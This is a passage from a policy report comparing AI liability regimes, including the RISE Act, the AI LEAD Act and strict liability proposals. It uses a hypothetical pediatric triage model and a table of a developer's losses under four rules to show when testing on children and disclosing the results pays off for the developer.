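A developer that published a very high failure rate might also have the least certain immunity, because the bill doesn't protect recklessness. A family could argue that it was reckless to sell a triage model known to fail so many children. The developer could answer that it had warned every buyer, or that nurses working alone made more errors.

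The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, examines several approaches to liability for AI agents. When the group announced its research, it warned that proposed federal and state safe harbors could give protection without providing meaningful governance in return. That criticism applies to the RISE Act insofar as a developer can get immunity with a card that omits the children's rate because the developer never measured it.

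### The same test result under four rules

The table compares what the triage developer loses each year, per hospital group, under each rule. These amounts include damages, any fall in price caused by disclosure and any payment for nurses, but not the cost of the test. Under the RISE Act, a developer caught hiding the result is assumed to lose its immunity and bear 70% of the losses.

| Rule | Does not test on children | Tests and hides the result | Tests and tells hospitals |
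|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays for everything | $0 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Developer pays for everything | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.7 million |
| Relative fault | $600,000 | $800,000 | $1.0 million |
| Immunity for disclosure | $0 | $350,000 | $700,000 |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because hospitals would pay more for a model if its developer covered the damages. Disclosure to hospitals is the developer's cheapest choice only when the developer pays all the damages. The EU Directive doesn't require that, because patients must still prove a defect.

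Competitors' behaviour could change the last row. If other developers began testing on children, a developer that didn't might fail the RISE Act's requirement to be as rigorous as its peers. Without immunity, it would bear 30% of the losses, or $600,000. That is still slightly less than the cost of telling hospitals, but a modest increase in its share of the fault would make telling them cheaper.

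These results depend on the assumed shares of fault and on the chance that a hidden report becomes public. They also apply only to a developer with bad results, because under deployer liability a developer with good results already gains by publishing them.

### Who wants whom to pay

AI developers have said more about safety than about compensation. At a White House meeting in September 2026, executives signed a document stating that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Neither position commits a company to compensating a hospital's patients. The developers' contracts are more specific and leave customers with most of the cost of wrong answers.

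Hospitals would benefit from a rule like the AI LEAD Act's, which would let them leave many lawsuits, although developers would probably raise prices to cover the damages. Professionals have more reason to worry about the RISE Act, because they would remain liable. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, professional associations will probably examine how the new documents would affect existing standards of care. The article also suggests that industry lobbyists may seek broader rights to redact, while public-interest groups may want faster disclosure.

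The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, support holding developers financially responsible, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But existing law doesn't settle how much a developer owes when a customer's instructions helped cause the harm. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, without specifying the penalty for failing to do so.

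Hawley wants developers to be liable for reckless design and users to be liable for reckless deployment. Another Senate proposal, a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the September hearing to make developers strictly liable. He said that existing civil law could already deal with many AI cases, but that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for people. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes the related difficulty that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what autonomous systems will do. Negligence rules would leave victims uncompensated when reasonable testing could not have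 revealed a danger. Strict liability would cover some of those cases, though a developer can't disclose a risk that nobody could have found.

Some advocates would limit strict liability to the gravest harms. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends it for developers and some deployers in cases of attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would apply it to leading developers for catastrophic harm, on the grounds that no single victim or deployer could absorb or insure such losses. Neither proposal would change who pays for ordinary triage errors, because a hospital group can absorb or insure the loss from one misjudged fever.
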